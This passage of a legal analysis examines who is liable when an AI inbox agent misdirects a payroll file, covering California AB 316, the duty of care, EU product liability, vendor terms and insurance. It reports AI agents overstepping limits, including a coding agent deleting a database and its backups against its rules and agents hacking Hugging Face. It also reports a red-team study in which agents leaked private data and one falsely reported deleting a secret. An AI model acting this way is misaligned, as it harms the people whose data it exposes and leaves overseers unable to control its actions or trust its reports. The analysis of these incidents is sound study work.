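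The rule is narrow because the company keeps its other defences and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or organisations. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify this. For example, the company may not argue that it is free of responsibility because the agent picked the address by itself, but it may argue that it tested the agent on 5,000 messages without a wrong address and that a faulty update from the vendor caused the error.

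These arguments are hard to tell apart, because a company can describe almost any autonomous act as one it could not have foreseen. The statute still prevents the company from assigning a share of the fault to the software, since software is neither a person nor an organisation. It would also make it hard for the company to use the "computational frolic" defence, under which a user escapes liability because the agent abandoned its goal.

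Blaming the vendor may not reduce what the company has to pay at first. In California, defendants who share fault are each liable for a victim's full economic loss. If thieves took $200,000 from workers and the vendor was 60% at fault, the workers could collect all $200,000 from the company, which would then have to recover $120,000 from the vendor.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that, even before AB 316, state law made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the state's labour federation supported it.

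### Evidence that mailbox accidents happen

An employer that knows about earlier accidents cannot easily call the next one unforeseeable. The most detailed evidence comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, the open-source software that Summer Yue had connected to her inbox. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and broad control over their own isolated computers. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. (The paper has 38 authors, but not all of them took part in the testing.)

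The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Three of the failures are particularly relevant to an office:

- One agent gave a person with no authority over it a list of 124 emails, including senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with that person.
- Another disclosed a Social Security number, bank details and medical information from its owner's ordinary correspondence. The researchers had invented the information and planted it there.
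- A third failure began when someone asked an agent to delete a secret. The agent wiped its own email set-up and reported success, but the message was still in the account on the mail provider's website.

The agents also resisted some of the researchers' attempts, for example by refusing to help fake an email's sender.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example, and did not try to measure how often agents fail. The study therefore helps the workers prove foreseeability but does not provide the probability needed for the *Carroll Towing* formula. An office product with restricted permissions may fail much less often than an experimental agent with almost no restrictions. But the agent in the running example can open every mailbox in the company, so a single failure could expose far more people.

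The study also deals mostly with people who set out to cause trouble, whereas nobody attacked the company's agent. The deletion of Yue's mail is closer to an ordinary accident. It was only one incident, but it shows that a typed instruction to ask before acting is a weak safeguard, even when an expert writes it.

Mainstream office software has failed too. In early 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a fault had led Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite company policies meant to prevent this. Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already allowed to see, but it would still matter to an employer whose only protection for payroll data was a confidentiality label.

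More serious incidents elsewhere have made it harder for employers to claim they didn't know the risks. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes how poorly contained OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using advanced agents will increasingly have to show reasonable safeguards as such incidents become easier to foresee. That is likely, although a hacking incident is weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant picks the wrong recipient.

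### The emerging standard of care

No statute lists the precautions a reasonable employer takes with an inbox agent. Courts can consider official guidance and what similar companies do, but neither is decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most of the industry did not provide them.

The most authoritative guidance so far is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released it on May 1 with the National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it covers both risks and safeguards and is for developers, vendors and operators of AI agents, including employers that run them.

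The guidance does not bind private employers, but the workers could use it to show that the risks were well known by May 2026. The company could reply that the guidance was written for more complicated systems. The law firm Reed Smith says it focuses on systems in which several AI agents work together, each with its own tools and permissions. That reply is reasonable for a simple drafting assistant but less convincing for an agent that can open 400 mailboxes and send attachments.

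Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has also rejected the idea that a "rogue" agent excuses a company. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Five days later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*).

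No rule, statute or court decision yet supports Ferguson's remarks on audit trails, as Brinsa notes. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far in concluding that they create a "de facto federal standard" under which companies need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Ferguson also took a narrow view of liability in 2024, when he opposed an FTC case against the AI writing service Rytr, arguing that a company is not liable merely because others could misuse its product. Good logs are still sensible, since an employer without them will find it hard to prove that it was careful.

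Ferguson's account does not fit every accident. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the firm's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Brinsa explains that the agent broke its written safety rules, but that it had also found a credential that let it delete the data, and the system did not require a second confirmation. In the chairs example, too, the agent ignored the price limit the company had given it. A careful employer therefore limits what the agent can do and does not rely on instructions alone.

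For the payroll file, a court could reasonably expect the company to have done the following:

- kept payroll data out of the agent's reach unless the agent needed it;
- required a person to approve files leaving the company, or restricted the agent to a list of known addresses;
- tested the agent on realistic mail before giving it access to every mailbox;
- kept logs, and checked independently whether an action the agent reported had really happened;
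- given someone the job of stopping the agent when it went wrong.

A small business might reasonably do less testing than a bank, but the first two precautions are cheap enough that its size would rarely excuse skipping them.

### When the vendor answers for a defective product

In the EU, the vendor may be liable without proof of carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The supplier of a defective AI model inside the product can be liable too.

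The directive also addresses the opacity objection. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The vendor can then try to disprove them.

The directive would probably not help the Madrid workers recover their stolen money, because it does not cover privacy violations or purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. A worker might have a claim if she developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after the leak, or if the agent deleted her only copies of family photographs from her work mailbox.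 The company cannot claim for its lost business records, because only individuals can use the directive.

An employer can become liable as a manufacturer if it *substantially modifies* the product outside the vendor's control and then puts it into service. Broadly, this means changing the product's purpose or performance in a way that the vendor did not anticipate in its risk assessment and that creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Retraining the model on company mail or writing code that bypasses the approval step might qualify, but choosing between settings the vendor offers rarely would. The employer would not be liable for defects in parts of the product that its changes did not affect.

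An agent the company installed before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later substantial modification can bring it under the new rules. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, so an employee who connects such a tool may have no manufacturer to sue if it deletes her photographs.

American law is less favorable to the victim. Herbosch argues that developers should often be strictly liable for harm caused by their AI, and suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which requires no proof of fault. No court has established that rule, and it would not help with the payroll file unless courts also extended product liability to financial loss. The workers could still sue the vendor for negligence, for example if it knew that the agent confused similar names but did not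 warn its customers.

### What the account holder risks

Whether the company can discipline the employee whose account sent the file depends on the country and on what she did. Most US employers, including those in California, can dismiss an employee without giving a reason. In the UK, if she has worked for the company long enough to claim unfair dismissal, a tribunal would consider whether the company had reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation, to believe she was at fault. In Spain, a disciplinary dismissal requires a serious and culpable breach.

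A reasonable investigation would include a review of the agent's log. If the company's own agent sent the file from her account without her knowledge, she did nothing wrong. If she had chosen "Don't ask again", the company would need to explain why it left that option available and whether it had warned her. The company has the strongest case against an employee who connected a banned tool, particularly if she knew about the ban and the tool had access to payroll data.

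Making her pay is harder. California's wage rules let employers deduct a loss from an employee's pay only if she caused it through dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence. New York also prohibits wage deductions for ordinary losses. California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, so if her colleagues sued her personally over an honest mistake, the company would probably have to pay.

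A British employer can deduct money from an employee's pay only if her contract allows it or she has agreed in writing beforehand. In theory, it can also sue her. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse his employer. Such claims are rare, partly because few employees could pay for a leak affecting 400 people. Spanish law bans fines deducted from wages, and Spanish courts generally require serious fault before an employee has to compensate her employer.

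If the company did sue her in California, AB 316 could apply to her too, because she "used" the agent. She could not then defend herself by saying that it acted autonomously. But she could point to the company's own fault in giving the agent access to the payroll file and letting it send attachments without approval.

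## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

If the workers win their claim over the payroll file, the vendor may owe the company part of the cost under their contract, and an insurer may pay more of it. Neither the contract nor the insurance changes whom the workers can sue.

A contract between the company and the vendor can contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, and a *liability cap*, a limit on what one side can owe. Both bind only the two companies. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that contracts cannot always override statutes or remove the basic duties to outsiders under tort law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the firm's warning that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators".

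Even if the vendor had accepted full responsibility for what the agent does, the workers could still sue the company for their whole loss, and the Spanish regulator could still fine the company. The company would then have to try to recover the money from the vendor, which might dispute the claim or be unable to pay. Similarly, under the GDPR, when a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can recover the other's share.

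### The suppliers' standard terms

A company of 400 people will usually have to accept a large vendor's standard terms or choose another product. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all make the customer mainly responsible for what an agent does, though their wording differs.

The most direct clause is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which make customers responsible for the actions its agentic features take and the content they share. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task, including setting limits and reviewing communications. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its licensing terms, makes the customer responsible for the design and use of any agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services. That wording fits an agent a company builds in Copilot Studio better than a finished product such as Copilot Cowork. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer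 responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output.

These clauses make it harder for the company to shift blame to the vendor, but they don't decide whether the company owes anything to a supplier or a worker. Workers could also cite OpenAI's oversight clause as evidence that the company knew the agent needed supervision.

The caps come from the vendors' main agreements. Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, reproduces the cap in the Microsoft Customer Agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's current agreement, which dates from January 1, 2026, has a twelve-month cap and an indemnity for intellectual property claims. The May 2025 version also has both terms.

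| Clause | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Online terms last revised November 15, 2026 | Service terms November 13, 2026; main agreement January 1, 2026 | None printed |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The customer, for agents it creates | The customer | The customer, for all activity under its account |
| Warranty | Service-level agreements for many services | The service works largely as documented (2025 version) | None for the service, which comes "as is" |
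| What the vendor's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | Fees for the product in the 12 months before the incident | Fees in the 12 months before the event | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Training on the customer's data | Not for generative foundation models, unless the customer instructs it | Not unless the customer agrees | Not unless the customer opts in |
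| Logs | An audit log in the product | Enterprise administrators may have access to logs | No specific promise |
| GDPR processor terms | A separate addendum, which prevails over the other terms | An addendum effective January 1, 2026 | An undated addendum |

The indemnities would cover the company if, for example, a publisher sued it because a reply the agent wrote had copied the publisher's text. They don't cover anything the agent did in the running example. Even for copyright claims, Microsoft and OpenAI can both refuse protection if the customer disabled the product's safety features.

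Vendors have a reason for drawing the line there. They chose the training data, so they control much of the copyright risk, while the customer decides which mailboxes the agent can open and whether anyone checks its replies. This argument is persuasive when an administrator gave the agent needless access to payroll files, but much less so when a faulty vendor update made the agent confuse two addresses, which no customer could have prevented.

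The terms also change often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions this year to the section on responsible use of its AI services. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio from the June terms without announcing it. Microsoft generally keeps the same terms for the length of a subscription but can add terms for new features. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's service terms prevail if they conflict with the main agreement, so a company that negotiates a better deal in the main agreement should add a clause saying the service terms cannot override it.

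An employer has no contract with the vendor when an employee connects a tool through her personal account. Anthropic, for example, applies its consumer terms to its assistant Claude Cowork when someone uses it through a personal plan, and its commercial terms when a company buys a team or enterprise plan. The consumer terms make the user responsible for all activity under her account. The employer cannot enforce the commercial terms' promises about model training or data deletion, even though its data may be in the account.

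### A $2 million loss

Suppose the agent costs $30 per user per month for 400 users, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, or $144,000 (400 × $30 × 12). If a payroll leak costs the company $2 million and the vendor is at fault, the vendor owes at most that amount and the company bears at least the remaining $1,856,000.

The company may recover less than that. It must show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult when the vendor promised so little about accuracy. The cap also depends on fees for the past year, so if the leak happened three months after the company started paying, the cap would be $36,000. For trial features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for them. An employer should therefore keep preview versions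 of an agent away from payroll data.

Some customers have obtained a higher cap. Law Insider lists a version of Microsoft's clause, found in two contracts, that sets the cap at 24 times the monthly fee. For this company the cap would be $288,000, and the company would still bear $1,712,000 of the loss.

A contract can make exceptions to its liability cap. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's liability is uncapped for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties, the customer can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, which the contract otherwise excludes, but the cap still applies to the total.

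The only exception to Anthropic's liability cap is for indemnities. However, California law governs its contracts with customers outside Europe, and the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A misdirected email would not normally count as wilful injury.

The exclusion of indirect losses would matter more if the company negotiated a high cap. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into an email marketing service that held a customer's list of addresses. The Eleventh Circuit treated the list's lost value as an indirect loss and refused to award it. If a company wants the vendor to pay for investigating a leak, notifying workers and compensating them, the contract should list those costs as direct losses.

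### When the employer has to cover the vendor

Customers also indemnify vendors. A client in California who objects to the agent reading her mail might sue the vendor instead of the employer. Under the 2025 OpenAI agreement, the customer must cover outsiders' claims related to the content it submits. Anthropic has a similar clause for the customer's inputs. Neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities, so a customer can owe more than the cap.

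If 200 correspondents each won $5,000 from the vendor under California's wiretapping law, the vendor could try to pass the whole $1 million to the employer. That is almost seven times the cap on what the vendor would owe the employer.

Anthropic's terms partly protect the employer, who does not have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. The employer could argue that a vendor liable for eavesdropping has by definition broken the law. The indemnity clause in the 2025 OpenAI agreement has no such exception, so an employer should ask for one.

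Both vendors also require customers to promise that they have the necessary rights to submit the data. Under OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025), customers must also promise that they have given any notices and obtained any consents that data protection law requires. An employer that has told nobody outside the company about its agent may breach that promise from the first day.

### What Article 28 of the GDPR adds

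Article 28 requires a written contract between a controller and its processor. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, and help the controller with breaches, impact assessments and people's requests about their data. It must also delete or return the data when the service ends, allow audits, and get the controller's authorisation before using another processor. The OpenAI and Anthropic addenda cover all of these points, but their standard wording deals poorly with some of the difficulties an inbox agent creates.

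OpenAI treats the settings a customer chooses as part of the customer's documented instructions, so an administrator who gives the agent access to every mailbox has, in legal terms, instructed OpenAI to process all of that mail.

Settings can also undo the limits on training. A customer that switches on Anthropic's "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic train models on its data. Because all three vendors can train if the customer agrees, a court that applies California's capability test might treat any of them as an outsider to the conversation. The employer would be safer if it blocked the setting and had the contract rule out training altogether. Anthropic can also keep and review the inputs and outputs of models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it has promised a customer not to retain data.

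The description of the data can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* lists the special categories of personal data, such as health information, as "None". OpenAI's addendum is more accurate because it states that users may include sensitive data unexpectedly. Almost any office mailbox contains such data, so the Madrid office should correct the list before signing.

Several companies may stand between the employer and the model's developer. The software company BRYTER, for example, offers its customers Claude models through Microsoft's cloud service. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* makes Anthropic a sub-processor of BRYTER, while the customer's contract is with BRYTER. Under the GDPR, BRYTER is liable to the customer for its sub-processors' mistakes, but a standard contract may limit that liability to the cap on BRYTER's own mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply their own caps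 to their sub-processors' mistakes in this way. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, and Anthropic gives them 15.

A vendor's duty to report breaches may not cover the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic promises to notify customers within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach of its security, and OpenAI promises notice "without undue delay". If the agent sends the payroll file to the wrong person, nobody has broken into the vendor's systems, so the employer will probably have to discover the mistake itself.

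### Clauses written for agents

The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in 2025, are a useful starting point for a better contract. They require suppliers to support logging and human oversight. But they were not written specifically for agents and leave liability to the rest of the contract, so an employer would have to adapt them.

A *limit on authority* could bar the agent from accepting any offer above $40,000. The company would want the vendor to pay if the agent accepted one anyway. The vendor would reply that a language model can misread an instruction and that the company chose to let it send acceptances. They could divide the risk according to how the limit is enforced. If the surrounding software is supposed to block the message, the vendor can reasonably guarantee that it will, because the vendor wrote that software. If the limit is only a sentence in the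 agent's instructions, the vendor cannot honestly promise that the model will always obey it.

An *approval threshold* requires a person's consent before certain actions, such as sending an attachment outside the company. The company would want the vendor to promise that individual employees cannot turn this off by choosing an option like "Don't ask again". Vendors worry that too many prompts make the product slow, and they may insist that the company take responsibility for anything a person approves. The company should agree to that only if the approval screen shows the full address and the attachment, because reviewers need to see both to catch mistakes.

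A *stop right* lets the customer halt the agent in every mailbox at once and cancel its pending actions. Vendors have little reason to refuse, and they usually reserve a similar right for themselves. Anthropic, for example, can suspend its service if it reasonably believes the service is at risk, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. The parties are more likely to disagree about whether the customer owes fees during a stop. The customer will not want to pay if a product fault made the stop necessary, but the vendor will not want to lose income each time a customer stops the agent as a precaution.

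Standard breach clauses cover break-ins but not wrong actions by the agent, and an *incident notice* clause can cover both. A vendor can fairly object that it cannot recognise most wrong actions, because an email to the wrong person looks like any other email, but it can see patterns across customers. A workable clause would require the vendor to report any fault that has caused unauthorised actions at other customers, and to preserve the logs when a customer reports an incident.

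A smaller vendor may accept all four clauses and a higher cap to win the business, but these terms protect the company only up to the amount the vendor can pay. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank cannot cover a $2 million loss, so the company should ask what insurance the vendor carries.

### Which insurance might respond

Companies usually buy several policies that each cover a different kind of claim. *Employment practices* insurance covers claims by staff, such as discrimination, retaliation and wrongful dismissal. *Cyber* insurance covers data breaches, including the cost of investigating them and notifying people. *General liability* insurance covers physical injury, property damage and some other wrongs, including certain privacy violations. *Professional liability* insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in services to clients.

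Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* sorts hypothetical accidents by the insurance claim they would lead to. An agent that leaks its login credentials would lead to a cyber claim. An agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a settlement offer to the wrong claimant would lead to an errors and omissions (E&O) claim. If two agents exchange confidential details about a client, both policies might be involved, and the insurers could argue over which should pay.

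For the running example, the likely positions are:

| What the agent did | Policy most likely to respond | What the insurer might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payroll file to a stranger | Cyber | Whether a mistake by the company's own software is a covered breach |
| Labelled a worker "disengaged", which led to her dismissal | Employment practices | Whether the policy covers penalties under laws on automated decisions |
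| Read the client's mail without consent | Cyber, or possibly general liability | Whether an exclusion for wiretapping or unlawful data collection applies |
| Accepted the supplier's price | Probably none | The price of the chairs is a business cost, not an insured loss |

General liability insurance once covered more privacy claims. In *West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* (2021), a tanning salon had given a customer's fingerprint data to one outside company. The Illinois Supreme Court held that this could count as "publication" and that the insurer had to defend the salon. By that reasoning, sending a payroll file to one stranger might qualify too. But many general liability policies now exclude data disclosures and leave them to cyber insurance.

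Insurance may also fail to cover what the company has promised its vendor. Liability policies often exclude liability that a business takes on by contract and would not otherwise have. If the vendor demands $1 million under the company's indemnity, the claim could be uninsured and have no contractual cap. The company should show the vendor's terms to its insurance broker before signing them.

An insurer could also refuse to pay because the company reported a claim late. Cyber and employment practices policies typically require the company to report a claim during the policy period. The company could miss that deadline if a lawyer's demand letter arrived by email and the AI agent filed it away without telling anyone.

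### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI, and a narrower one applies only to the part of the policy that covers privacy violations. An inbox agent built on a language model is generative AI because it produces text.

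The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Courts often interpret phrases such as "arising out of" broadly, so the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even when a person made the final mistake, such as a payroll clerk who sent a file to an address the agent had suggested.

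Verisk's exclusions probably reduce coverage for inbox agents less than their wording suggests, because many general liability policies already excluded data leaks and employment claims. Employers would lose more coverage if similar wording appeared in their cyber or employment practices policies. Insurers choose whether to add an exclusion, so a company has to check its own policies at each renewal.

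Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy could fill part of the gap, but its value depends on how it measures poor performance, since one misdirected email among 100,000 correct ones might not count.

### Why the risk is hard to price

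An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. If a $2 million leak has a 1% chance each year, the expected annual loss is $20,000, and at 5% it is $100,000. Nobody has enough claims data on inbox agents to know which figure is closer, and last year's data may be misleading because vendors keep updating their models.

Li gives two more reasons. Agents leave a thin audit trail, so an insurer may be unable to establish what went wrong, and they can behave differently in the same situation. US tort law has not settled whether an employer must pay when everyone was careful and the agent still made a mistake, so Li is too confident in considering the law largely settled on the basis that owners are responsible for what their agents do. An insurer has to price that legal uncertainty as well.

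Insurers also worry about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million leak. If the leaks are independent, it can expect about ten claims, or $20 million, in a typical year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one faulty update causes a leak at each of them, the claims reach $2 billion. Raising every customer's premium slightly would not cover that loss, so the insurer may set low coverage limits or exclude the risk.

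After paying a claim, an insurer can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights its customer had. So if the contract limits the vendor's liability to $144,000, the insurer can recover no more than that from the vendor. The company's cyber policy probably has a limit too. If the policy paid its full $1 million and the vendor paid $144,000, the company would still bear $856,000 of the $2 million loss.

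Insurers can reduce their uncertainty by asking applicants about permissions, logs and approval steps, but the answers have to stay true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells its insurer a person approves every outgoing attachment should make sure its employees cannot turn off the approvals.
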